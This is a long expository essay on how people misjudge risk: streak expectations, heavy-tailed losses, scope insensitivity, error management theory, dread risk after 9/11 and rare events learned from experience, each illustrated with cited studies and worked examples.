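Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett connected the expectation that one success will follow another with the search for food. In experiments they published in 2009, American undergraduates and Shuar people from Ecuador, who live by hunting and growing crops, played a computer game. Science News' *In the Zone* describes 100 trials in which a player decided whether to stay in one spot or move on to find what he wanted. Some players looked for fruit or birds' nests, others looked for parking spaces, and some predicted coin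 tosses. The sequences were all random, so no strategy could beat chance. Both groups still expected this pattern in every case, except for the American students predicting coin tosses. The expectation was strongest for natural resources.

Wilke and Barrett concluded that people expect clumps by default because food in the wild mostly came in clumps. Haselton and colleagues gave the same reason for how players left patches in the gathering game. Animals gather to mate, raise young and feed, and plants grow where the soil suits them. *Hot hand thinking in children* (Wilke, DeLaBruere and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 15 resources, including geese, cows, water, café seats and parking spaces. Clumps were much more common than random arrangements, and evenly spaced ones were very rare. Rhesus macaques, which also forage for clumped food, expect streaks too.

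Wilke and colleagues tested 346 children aged 3 to 10 in Berlin and in a small town in New York State. The children already strongly expected things to come in clumps, though this expectation weakened somewhat with age. This fits an inborn default better than the idea that people slowly learn to expect streaks. It isn't decisive, because clumps are common and even a three-year-old has had time to learn to expect them.

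Expecting streaks from a fair coin doesn't make guesses less accurate, because any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd (2011), in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, therefore designed a game in which expecting streaks could cost players money. They showed 238 students two slot machines that each displayed one of two symbols per turn. One machine was random. The other was either streaky or tended to alternate, and the experimenters told the students that one machine had a flaw they could exploit. Each student made 250 predictions and saw the result of each. The two students with the most correct predictions won $50.

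Students who had a streaky machine chose it for 70 percent of their free bets, while those who had an equally predictable alternating machine chose it for only 47 percent. In one condition the symbol changed on 70 percent of turns, so always betting on a change would have been right 70 percent of the time, but these students on average preferred the random machine. Science News adds that losing bets on slightly and moderately alternating sequences became more common as the game went on. Students preferred the alternating machine only when the symbol changed on 80 percent of turns, so it took strong evidence to overcome their default expectation.

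Outside the laboratory, the harm from expecting streaks depends on what produces the events. Scheibehenne and colleagues mention geysers, which erupt at intervals. A visitor who expects streaks would take a long quiet spell as a sign of more quiet, when it means an eruption is close. The same mistake would be possible with any danger that builds up between events. In a casino, where the events are independent, a belief in streaks can't change the odds but might keep a player betting. Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2015), in *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers*, suggest that people who see more streaks may be more drawn to gambling.

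### The cost of assuming the wrong tail

The *tail* of a distribution is the part with the extreme values. In a heavy tail, these values are far more likely than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution, whose probabilities shrink by a constant factor with each equal step. Suppose that a company's losses from accidents average €10 million each. If the losses are exponential, the chance that one of them exceeds x million is

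P(loss > x) = e^(−x/10)

For €100 million this is e^−10, or about 0.000045, which is one loss in 22,000.

If the losses instead follow a Pareto distribution, the standard power law for sizes, the chance of a loss above x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the *tail index*. A lower tail index means a heavier tail. The average loss is a × m/(a − 1), which is 3m when the tail index is 1.5. An average of €10 million therefore requires an m of €3.33 million, and the chance of a loss above €100 million is (3.33/100)^1.5, or about 0.006. About one loss in 164 is that large, roughly 134 times as many as under the exponential distribution.

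| Size of loss | Exponential | Pareto, tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above €20 million | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Above €30 million | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Above €50 million | 0.67% | 1.7% |
| Above €100 million | 0.0045% | 0.61% |
| Above €200 million | 0.0000002% | 0.22% |

Losses above €20 million or €30 million are less common under the Pareto distribution, and the median loss is smaller, at €5.3 million against €6.9 million. So a manager who compared two companies by their usual accidents would mistake the more dangerous one for the safer one. Even after 100 accidents under the Pareto distribution, there is a better than even chance that none has cost more than €100 million.

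The shape of the distribution also matters while a loss is still growing. Suppose the bill for an accident has already reached €50 million. If losses are exponential, the average final bill for such accidents is €60 million, because the expected extra is always €10 million. Under the Pareto distribution, the average is €150 million. The exponential forecast adds a constant to the current figure, as with pharaohs' reigns, while the Pareto forecast multiplies it, as with film grosses. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's students used the right method for both, but they already knew that a few films earn far more than most. If people infer the shape for an unfamiliar hazard from something more familiar, as the pharaoh answers suggest, someone who likens a new kind of industrial accident to a car crash will probably expect too thin a tail.

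*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies research on heuristics to dangers to humanity as a whole, and it collects several cases of this kind. One is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its founders, which had borrowed $125 billion against less than $5 billion of its own money. In 1998 markets moved in a way that was almost impossible under its historical model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day. The founders later called this a "10-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. Under a bell curve, a daily loss that large should happen less than once in 10²³ days, and the universe is only about 5 × 10¹² days old. Yudkowsky remarks that the event obviously wasn't that improbable. The bell curve greatly understated the chance of such a loss.

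Yudkowsky quotes a 1962 study in which people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Later research found that dams and levees made floods rarer but raised the average damage per year, because each flood did much more harm. Apparently people felt safe and took fewer precautions. Where flooding stops altogether, residents no longer have even small floods to remind them of the risk. Yudkowsky concludes that people seldom extrapolate from small hazards to large ones.

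### Judging a death toll by its rank

The examples so far have been about how likely a large loss is, but people also have to judge how bad it would be. In the British Academy Review (2010), the psychologist Christopher Olivola asks readers to imagine two disasters, one with 10 dead and one with 1,000. Another 10 deaths feels like a huge change in the first disaster and a trivial one in the second.

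Olivola and Namika Sagara had proposed an explanation in 2009, that people have no fixed scale for deaths and instead compare a new toll with others they remember. On this account, their shock is proportional to the share of remembered tolls that the new one equals or exceeds. The psychologist Neil Stewart and colleagues had earlier proposed the same process for money and time, which they called *decision by sampling*.

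People's feelings then depend on what they have heard about. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes how Olivola and Sagara measured this. They collected the death tolls of natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007, counted the news headlines that reported each number of deaths, and asked people to recall deadly events and estimate how many had died. All three distributions came close to a power law, with many small tolls and few large ones. Large tolls got more than their share of headlines, but most headlines still reported small ones.

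Suppose a man remembers ten events, with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 300 and 2,000 deaths. His reactions would be as follows:

| New death toll | Remembered tolls it equals or exceeds | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,010 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 million | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

Every toll above 2,000 gets the same score because it exceeds every toll he remembers. If he read about the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed at least 25 million people, and added it to his list, 5,000 deaths and 5 million deaths would still get the same score, 10 out of 11. To feel the difference, he would need to remember events with tolls in between.

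The account also explains why people tend to gamble with lives. Many prefer an even chance of 200 deaths or none to 100 certain deaths. The man with the ten memories would feel the same shock, 0.8, at 100 deaths as at 200. The gamble's average shock is therefore 0.4, half that of the certain deaths, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

Olivola and Sagara tested the idea in two further ways. In an experiment, they varied which deadly events people saw, and this changed people's choices between risky and certain losses of life. They also surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Indians and Indonesians, who hear of mass deaths more often, distinguished better between large death tolls and were less inclined to choose the risky option. The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because the researchers controlled what people saw, whereas the four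 countries differ in many other ways, including wealth and trust in official figures.

Taken literally, the rank account implies that the man in the example would prefer a 90 percent chance of 5 million deaths, with an average shock of 0.9, to 5,000 certain deaths, with a shock of 1. Probably few people would choose this if they saw both numbers. Rank describes how shocked people feel better than it describes the choices they make after comparing the numbers.

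### Do larger numbers move people at all?

People's concern for a problem, or what they would pay to solve it, hardly changes with its size. Psychologists call this broader pattern *scope insensitivity* or scope neglect. In the best-known study, from 1993, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Yudkowsky reports the average answers as $80, $78 and $88.

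Few people remember any figures for drowned birds, so a number's rank among remembered disasters can't easily explain this result. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and put a price on their reaction, which is the same whatever the number. Other researchers proposed that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for the environment. Each group in the study also saw only one of the three numbers, so participants couldn't notice that their answers didn't reflect a hundredfold difference.

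People expect the number of victims to affect how sad they feel. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment with newspaper articles about either 5 or 10,000 victims. Participants asked to predict their feelings expected to be sadder about 10,000 victims, but those who read the articles were no sadder about 10,000 than about 5.

In other studies, concern rises with the number of lives but lags far behind it. Yudkowsky cites one in which the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold and people's willingness to pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) relates the language of death in each country's tweets to its daily death count with the formula

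response = constant × deaths^β

In this model, the response is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power β. If β were 1, doubling the deaths would double the response, but with a β of 0.32 it takes roughly ten times as many deaths to double it. Where the fit was statistically significant, β lay between 0.085 and 0.36, a range that includes the 0.32 measured in earlier laboratory experiments. The drinking-water answers correspond to a β of about 0.22.

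Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people valued the same number of saved lives less when more lives were at risk. They called this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with how people stop noticing a small change in a strong light. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, writes that a person's life is precious to others when it is the only one in danger but loses value as part of a larger tragedy.

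Real donations suggest that large death tolls do have an effect. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* analysed gifts after natural disasters and found that the amount donated depended on how many people had died, not on how many survivors were affected. Donors were therefore sensitive to scale, but the number of affected survivors would have been a better guide to how much help to send, because survivors receive the aid.

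*The Risks We Dread* (2012) offers a rival to the rank account, proposing that fear of a risk peaks when it could kill about as many people as a person knows. Participants said how many deaths it would take to produce each of five levels of fear. In one experiment the medians were 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100 deaths, and the median participant had a social circle of 77 people. Most participants reached maximum fear at 500 deaths or fewer. On this account, news of larger disasters elsewhere wouldn't raise the number of deaths at which fear peaks, because it wouldn't change how many people someone knows. Olivola and Sagara's results favour comparison with remembered death tolls. But they measured judgements of losses and choices between them, whereas this study measured fear, and people may use different comparisons for each.

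### Deaths on the scale of extinction

The worst catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, including about 60 million in the Second World War. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that larger tolls, such as 500 million deaths, and especially human extinction, make people switch to a different way of thinking, as if these events belonged to a "separate magisterium". People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks they respond to extinction as a phrase they know from novels and films, and forget that it includes the deaths of their own families.

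The research on death tolls supports part of this. If people judge a toll by its rank among those they remember, every toll above the largest feels alike, including extinction. But that doesn't explain why people would start to think differently about extinction. The man in the example would be as shocked by it as by anything else he could imagine, and would have no reason to become flippant. The formula from the Twitter study, by contrast, has no ceiling. With a β of 0.32, the death of all 8 billion people would produce a response about eight times as strong as the death of 10 million, although 8 billion deaths is far outside the range in which anyone has measured β.

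Yudkowsky calls his claim an anecdotal observation, and he wrote in 2008 that there were no experiments yet on the psychology of such risks. Another possible explanation for the anecdotes is that people talk calmly about many terrible things when nothing they say will affect the outcome. An oncologist can discuss survival rates calmly and still be devastated when her own child falls ill. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give people a decision with real consequences, such as how to divide money between preventing a disaster that might kill 50 million people and one that might kill everyone.

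## Biases towards the cheaper error

The best response to a possible danger depends on how likely it is and on how much harm each possible mistake would do, which is usually unequal. A hiker loses only a moment if she jumps back from a stick, but she may die if she steps on a snake. If she can't tell them apart in time, she is better off jumping back, even if most of the things she jumps at are sticks. According to *error management theory*, habits like this evolved through natural selection.

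### How much danger justifies a response

Suppose the hiker sees a dark, curved shape that has a probability p of being a snake. Jumping when it is a stick is a false alarm, and staying put when it is a snake is a miss. The harm of each mistake is how much worse off it leaves her than the right choice would have, so a right choice has zero harm.

Jumping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and staying put has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Jumping is therefore better when

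(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99. Jumping away from a snake-like shape then does less harm on average than ignoring it if the chance that it is a snake is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. If 2 in every 100 such shapes are snakes, jumping away from all 100 produces 98 false alarms and 98 units of harm, while ignoring them all produces 2 misses and 198 units of harm.

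McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + z), where z is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. The threshold is 50 percent when the two losses are equal, 25 percent when the loss from a miss is three times as large and 10 percent when it is nine times as large. Because the threshold falls fastest when z is small, even a modest difference between the losses can change behaviour a great deal.

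*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences. Smoke alarms go off when someone burns toast, and people put up with this because an alarm that never did so might also miss a fire. Nesse argues that pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety work in the same way. In his example, running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 percent. His formula looks different because running uses 100 calories even when there is a lion, so an attack is only 9,900 calories worse than running, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1 percent.

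Nesse adds that 99 percent of such responses will be false alarms. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, and the share will be lower if some noises are more obviously made by lions. The principle explains why doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever safely, since most of these responses are stronger than the patient needs. It also explains why suppressing them is occasionally disastrous, as when a patient who cannot cough after surgery develops pneumonia.

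### Signs of an evolved bias

Engineers deliberately choose how sensitive a smoke alarm is. According to error management theory, natural selection similarly biased human judgement towards the less harmful of two errors wherever the same error was consistently less harmful over many generations. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in social judgment*, conclude that a bias doesn't show that the mind has a design flaw, though whether such a bias is rational is a separate question.

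The best perceptual evidence is a bias in how people hear rising tones. *The Paranoid Optimist*, by Haselton and Nettle, describes experiments in which the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables. Listeners judged approaching sounds to be faster than matched receding ones, and closer when the distance was the same. Expecting a falling rock slightly too early wastes a moment, but someone who expects it too late may be hit. Haselton and colleagues add that the effect occurs with tones but not with broadband noise, a hiss that mixes many frequencies. They take this as a sign of design, because tones come mostly from living things and usually from a single source.

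In another study, German adults and Shuar people from Ecuador watched animations of moving figures and said what the figures were doing. Both groups could tell chasing from following or courting, but when they were wrong, they were more inclined to see a chase that wasn't there than any other intention. The researchers suggested that missing a real pursuer had been the more harmful mistake.

The theory's best-known application is to courtship. In a 1982 experiment, a man and a woman who had never met talked while a hidden man and woman watched. The male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than the female observers did, and more than she reported herself. The theory's explanation is that men who missed an opportunity lost more offspring than men who were turned down. Haselton and colleagues cite many studies with similar results, including one in which men didn't overrate their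 sisters' interest. They also cite one study, which they call an anomaly, that found men were worse at telling friendliness from interest but not biased in either direction.

All these findings fit the theory, but a bias can easily be made to fit it. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest that most or all psychological biases could be described as error management, since two mistakes are hardly ever equally harmful. That breadth is also a weakness, because nobody can measure how much harm mistakes did to our ancestors, and a researcher who already knows the direction of a bias can usually think of a reason why the opposite mistake was worse. The theory is more convincing when it predicts a detail in advance, such as where a bias should disappear.

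### Caution without a false belief

McKay and Efferson mainly object that caution doesn't require a mistaken belief. The hiker who knows that 2 percent of the shapes are snakes jumps at all of them because jumping takes little effort. Her belief is correct and ordinary expected utility theory already explains what she does, although an observer who saw only her behaviour might think she greatly overestimated the number of snakes.

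They therefore separate two kinds of bias. A person has a *behavioural bias* if she makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. She has a *cognitive bias* if her beliefs differ systematically from those of someone who weighs all the available evidence by Bayes's rule. When one mistake does more harm than the other, that is a good reason for a behavioural bias but not for a cognitive one. Suppose a rock will land in three seconds. Believing that it will land in two and a half makes a person get ready early, but she would be equally safe if she knew the correct time and left herself half a second to spare. She would then also have the right figure if she needed to work out whether there was time to pull a child clear.

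This distinction matters when conditions change. Someone with accurate beliefs and a safety margin can adjust the margin as soon as she learns that the consequences of an error are different, but someone with a distorted belief has to discover the distortion first.

Error management theory therefore needs the extra assumption that something prevented selection from giving people accurate beliefs. If beliefs were bound to be somewhat wrong, it would be better for them to be wrong in the less harmful direction. McKay and Efferson say that earlier accounts of the theory left this assumption out. They suggest that the brain circuits for accurate inference might use too much energy, but leave the question to others.

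Johnson and colleagues, including Haselton, reply with a list of possible constraints. People often lack reliable figures for probabilities and consequences, and combining several such figures is slow and prone to error. A biased belief might form faster or use less energy, and it might need only a small change to an existing brain. Selection can also fail to reach a better design when an intermediate stage would leave the population worse off. These constraints are plausible, but listing them doesn't show that any of them produced a particular bias. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, accept that a biased belief can be optimal but say that a proper theory might have to analyse how the constraints themselves evolved.

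An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying the costs of mistakes independently of the supposed trigger of an evolved bias. Efferson, McKay and Fehr did this with 670 people in Zurich (*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, 2020). A die roll set a hidden state to red with a probability of one third and to blue otherwise. Each participant saw a private signal that was right 60 percent of the time and then guessed the colour. In some sessions, either mistake left the participant 6 francs worse off than a correct guess. In others, wrongly guessing blue cost 12 francs.

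By Bayes's rule, someone should put the chance of red at 43 percent after seeing a red signal and 25 percent after seeing a blue one. With equal costs, the formula sets the threshold for guessing red at 50 percent, so nobody should guess it. With unequal costs, the threshold is 6/(6 + 12), or 33 percent, so people should guess red whenever the signal is red, which happens about 47 percent of the time. People guessed red more often than predicted in both cases, 16.9 percent of the time with equal costs and 58.8 percent with unequal costs. But doubling the cost of one mistake raised the share of red guesses by about 42 percentage points, close to the predicted 47.

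The researchers also tried to trigger an evolved bias towards seeing hidden agents. For some participants, the instructions described gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments that "we" would give. This wording had no detectable effect. On-screen wording is a weak substitute for a real hidden enemy, so the bias may still exist, but the costs participants faced in the experiment explained their choices well without it.

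A test gives better evidence of a distorted belief if acting on that belief loses money. McKay and Efferson proposed testing the expectation of streaks with outcomes that tend to alternate. Scheibehenne and colleagues did this with slot machines, and many players chose a random machine over a predictable alternating one. Those players had nothing to gain from the mistake, so unequal costs can't explain it.

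### When the threshold is out of date

A person's threshold, whether inherited or learned, suits particular amounts of harm from misses and false alarms. Suppose a miss becomes 1,000 times as harmful, so that it does 99,000 units of harm, while a false alarm still does 1. The threshold should fall to 1/99,001, or about 0.001 percent. Someone who keeps her old threshold of 1 percent will ignore warnings that have a 0.5 percent chance of being true. Out of 1,000 such warnings, five will be true, and ignoring them will do 495,000 units of harm. Responding to all 1,000 would have done 995. Her threshold is now about 1,000 times too high, though she may feel very careful because she responds to warnings that are 99 percent likely to be false.

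A change in how common the danger is causes a different problem. The hiker doesn't see probabilities. She sees a shape and has to judge how snake-like it is. Haselton and Nettle therefore express the threshold as an amount of evidence. If b is the share of all shapes that are snakes, she should jump when

(chance that a snake looks like this) / (chance that a stick looks like this) > [(1 − b)/b] × C(false alarm)/C(miss)

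With the original costs of 1 and 99, and one snake for every nine sticks, the right-hand side is 9/99, or 1/11. She should jump unless a stick is at least eleven times as likely as a snake to produce what she sees. If only one shape in 1,000 is a snake, the right-hand side is 999/99, or about 10, and she should jump only if a snake is more than about ten times as likely as a stick to produce what she sees.

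Suppose she learned how much evidence to require in one of these places, then moves to the other and sees shapes on the path that a snake and a stick are equally likely to produce. If she has moved to where snakes are rare, she will jump at 1,000 such shapes for a total loss of 999, compared with 99 if she had ignored them. If she has moved to where snakes are common, she will ignore 100 such shapes for a total loss of 990, compared with 90 if she had jumped. The second mistake is also harder to correct, because the first snake she ignores may kill her.

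False alarms can also become more harmful as they accumulate. The formula assigns the same harm to the fiftieth false alarm of the day as to the first, but a forager who has already run from forty-nine noises may have no time left to find food. If the harm from the next false alarm is 99, the same as from a miss, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 50 percent.

People also stop heeding alarms that keep going off for nothing, and EE World's *Smoke detectors and alarms* notes that people who have repeated nuisance alarms often disable their detectors. Suppose a very sensitive model detects 99 percent of fires but 30 percent of households disconnect it, while a less sensitive model detects 90 percent and only 5 percent disconnect it. The first model warns of 69 percent of fires and the second of about 86 percent, so the less sensitive model protects more people. According to NIST's *How Do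 Smoke Detectors Work?*, a working alarm cuts the risk of dying in a home fire by 55 percent. If the alarm itself accounts for all of that reduction, disconnecting it more than doubles the risk.

Better information eases this trade-off. Some newer detectors also measure how quickly smoke builds up, which helps to tell a fire from burnt toast. Nesse argues more generally that when real danger is easier to tell from harmless noise, false alarms can fall without any loss of safety. But the early signs of a disaster that has never happened are hard to tell from noise, because nobody has a record of them.

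False alarms can also provoke the danger they were meant to guard against. Johnson and colleagues cite an argument from international relations that a state does better to overestimate a rival's hostility than to be caught unarmed. They warn elsewhere that when two parties manage errors in this way, each one's bias can strengthen the other's. If one country arms because its neighbour might be hostile, the neighbour has new evidence of hostility and a reason to arm as well. A false alarm that seemed a minor error to each country then makes war more likely.

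### Driving after 11 September 2001

A *dread risk* is an unlikely event that kills many people at once, such as a plane crash or a terrorist attack. People often neglect dangers they have never experienced, but the attacks of 11 September 2001, watched on television around the world, led many Americans to stop flying. Some of them drove instead.

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) used US Department of Transportation figures to test whether driving instead of flying after the attacks led to more road deaths. The last three months of 2001 had about 350 more road deaths than the average for the same months in the previous five years, according to *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills*. By comparison, 266 people were killed aboard the four hijacked planes, according to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*. Gigerenzer later extended the analysis to a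 full year and estimated that about 1,500 Americans had died on the road while trying to avoid the risk of flying.

The estimate depends on how many deaths there would have been without the attacks. About 42,000 people were dying on American roads each year, so 1,500 is less than 4 percent of the total. Traffic was also growing each year, so an average of earlier years could be too low a baseline. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a critique, raises another problem. The *ecological fallacy* is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. National totals can show that flying fell while road deaths rose, but they can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

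Regional figures provide a stronger test. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, found that the rise in deaths varied widely by region and was largest where driving had increased most. Proximity to New York, where the attacks had caused the most distress, explained some of the extra driving, but the opportunity to drive (the number of cars and the length of the highways) explained more. This makes it less likely that the extra deaths were a coincidence, although the study compares regions, not individual travellers.

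Attacks in other countries had different consequences. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that Spaniards took the train less after the March 2004 Madrid train bombings, but road traffic and fatal accidents didn't increase. The paper offers a social and political explanation for the contrast with the United States. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) examines London after the July 2005 bombings. People used the Underground less and cycled more, and over six months there were 214 extra cycling casualties, including injuries, a rise of 15.4 percent. The study found no increase in car accidents. People avoided the attacked form of transport in all three countries, but the harm that followed depended on what they used instead.

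In setting their threshold for avoiding a flight, the American travellers counted only the few hours they would lose to a false alarm and left out the danger of the drive. Suppose a drive of 1,000 kilometres has a 4 in a million chance of killing a traveller. Flying is then more dangerous only if more than 4 flights in a million end with the loss of everyone aboard. With 25,000 flights a day, that would mean losing more than one plane every ten days. Planes were not lost that often, but nobody could be sure they wouldn't be in October 2001, a month after terrorists had hijacked four planes in one morning.

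### Why deaths all at once are so frightening

One hypothesis is that dread risks were worse for our ancestors because they lived in small groups. Suppose a band of 50 people needs at least 25 to find food and defend itself. If one person dies each year and one child survives to replace them, the band can lose 30 people over 30 years and still have 50 members. If 30 die on the same day, the remaining 20 may not survive. An extra fear of events that kill many people at once would have been a sensible form of error management. The finding that fear peaks when the number of deaths is about the size of a person's social circle fits this hypothesis.

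The argument no longer applies in the same way in a country of nearly 300 million, where the deaths of 3,000 people in one day don't threaten the survival of everyone else. It makes no difference to the families whether others died at the same time. The hypothesis is difficult to test because nobody can observe how ancestral bands fared after such losses.

There are also simpler explanations. Drivers feel in control of the car, whereas passengers can't do anything about a hijacking. Pictures of the attacks were everywhere, and people judge events they can easily recall to be more likely. *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills* also suggests that evolution has prepared people to fear certain things, so the height and confinement of flying could be enough to frighten them. Some travellers may not have been especially afraid and just wanted to avoid the longer airport queues. The fall in train travel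 in Madrid and London suggests that height isn't the whole explanation, but confinement and lack of control could still play a part, since passengers on crowded trains experience both.

Some of this fear is in proportion to the risk. Deaths from terrorism are heavy-tailed, so a typical year is a poor guide to the average. Gigerenzer points out in *Fear Of Dread Risks* that lightning kills more Americans than terrorism does in a typical year. But if one year in fifty brings an attack that kills 3,000 people, that attack alone adds 60 deaths a year to the average, which is more than lightning kills, though still far fewer than die on the roads.

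## Learning about rare events from small samples

After September 2001, Americans feared a danger that nearly everyone had watched on television. Most rare dangers get no such publicity, and people judge them largely by what has happened to them so far. If an event has probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of never meeting it in n occasions is

(1 − p)^n

For the town with a 1 percent chance of a damaging earthquake each year, this gives the 82 percent chance of 20 years without one. The table shows the chance of never experiencing an event in some other cases.

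| Probability on each occasion | 7 occasions | 20 occasions | 100 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 93% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

If a rare event has probability p on each occasion, a person needs about 0.7/p occasions for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3/p for a 95 percent chance. For a 1 percent event, that means 69 and 299 occasions.

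Suppose 1,000 people each face 20 occasions on which an event has a 1 percent chance of happening. About 818 of them never experience it, 165 experience it once and 17 experience it more than once. If they all judge by their own experience, the 818 will think the event never happens, and the others will think it happens at least 5 percent of the time. Their estimates average about 1 percent, but most people neglect the event and the rest greatly overestimate it, even though they all remember their experience perfectly.

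### Why people stop after a few draws

Small samples are often good enough. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) asks how many possibilities a person should imagine before deciding, given that imagining each one takes time. Vul and colleagues think much the same reasoning applies to collecting evidence from the world.

They compare the problem to betting on a bent coin. Suppose a player may toss the coin a few times before she bets on the next toss, and that every degree of bias is equally likely. She will be right 50 percent of the time with no practice tosses, 67 percent with one, 70 percent with three and 71 percent with five. Knowing the coin's exact bias would raise this only to 75 percent, so the first toss brings two thirds of the possible benefit.

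The case for small samples is stronger when sampling takes time. Suppose a bettor has 100 seconds to bet on a series of different coins and wins $1 for each correct bet. A bet takes one second and a practice toss takes a tenth of a second. If she never practises, she makes 100 bets and wins about $50. With one practice toss per bet, she makes 91 bets and wins about $61. With three tosses per bet she wins about $54, and with five about $48, because the extra accuracy doesn't make up for the lost time.

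People also seem to take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 experiments in which participants repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would come next. The more money participants could gain by always choosing the more likely outcome, the more samples they appeared to use (a correlation of 0.61). But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the researchers inferred the number of samples from participants' choices.

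### When a missed outcome is ruinous

The player with the coins loses the same amount each time she is wrong, but the argument for small samples weakens when one mistake can do far more harm than the others. Suppose a shortcut saves a driver €1 on 99 trips in 100 and leads to a €1,000 accident on the other. It costs her about €9 a trip on average, yet after 20 trips there is an 82 percent chance that she has seen only savings. She would be right to expect another saving on the next trip, but taking the shortcut would still be a mistake because of the average loss. When losses are heavy-tailed, outcomes she hasn't seen can account for even more of the average.

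Vul and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of Russian roulette, in which five of the six chambers are empty. A player who imagines a single spin has a five in six chance of imagining an empty chamber and concluding that the game is safe. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu calculate that the player would have to imagine 51 spins to refuse the game at least 99.99 percent of the time.

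Their next example is a risk such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster a billion times as important as any other outcome. If any other outcome counts as one unit, the average loss is about 1,000 units per ride, so the rider should refuse. But if she imagined outcomes as often as they really occur, she would need to imagine nearly 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. Learning from real rides would be worse, because the disaster might kill her.

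### Reading the odds and meeting them

People who read about a rare event often treat it differently from people who learn about it by experience. A parent who looks up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93 percent chance of never having seen one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) open *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* with this example, and suggest that the difference may help explain why doctors and patients disagree.

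They tested the idea on 100 students in Haifa, who chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click on each as often as they liked, seeing one randomly drawn outcome per click. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
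|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third pair most resembles a decision about insurance. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent risked the large loss, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled. Across all the pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people gave rare outcomes less weight after sampling. Greg Barron and Ido Erev had found a similar pattern a year earlier in a task where people made the same choice repeatedly and learned from the results, so the pattern doesn't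 depend on making only one choice.

The students clicked a median of only 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This affected their choices. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that contained it 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

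*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from 80 sets of such choices, with more than 6,000 participants. Participants who could stop when they liked made a median of 20 draws, and in 36 percent of cases they never saw at least one possible outcome. The average gap between choices made after reading and after sampling was 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, much smaller than in the first study.

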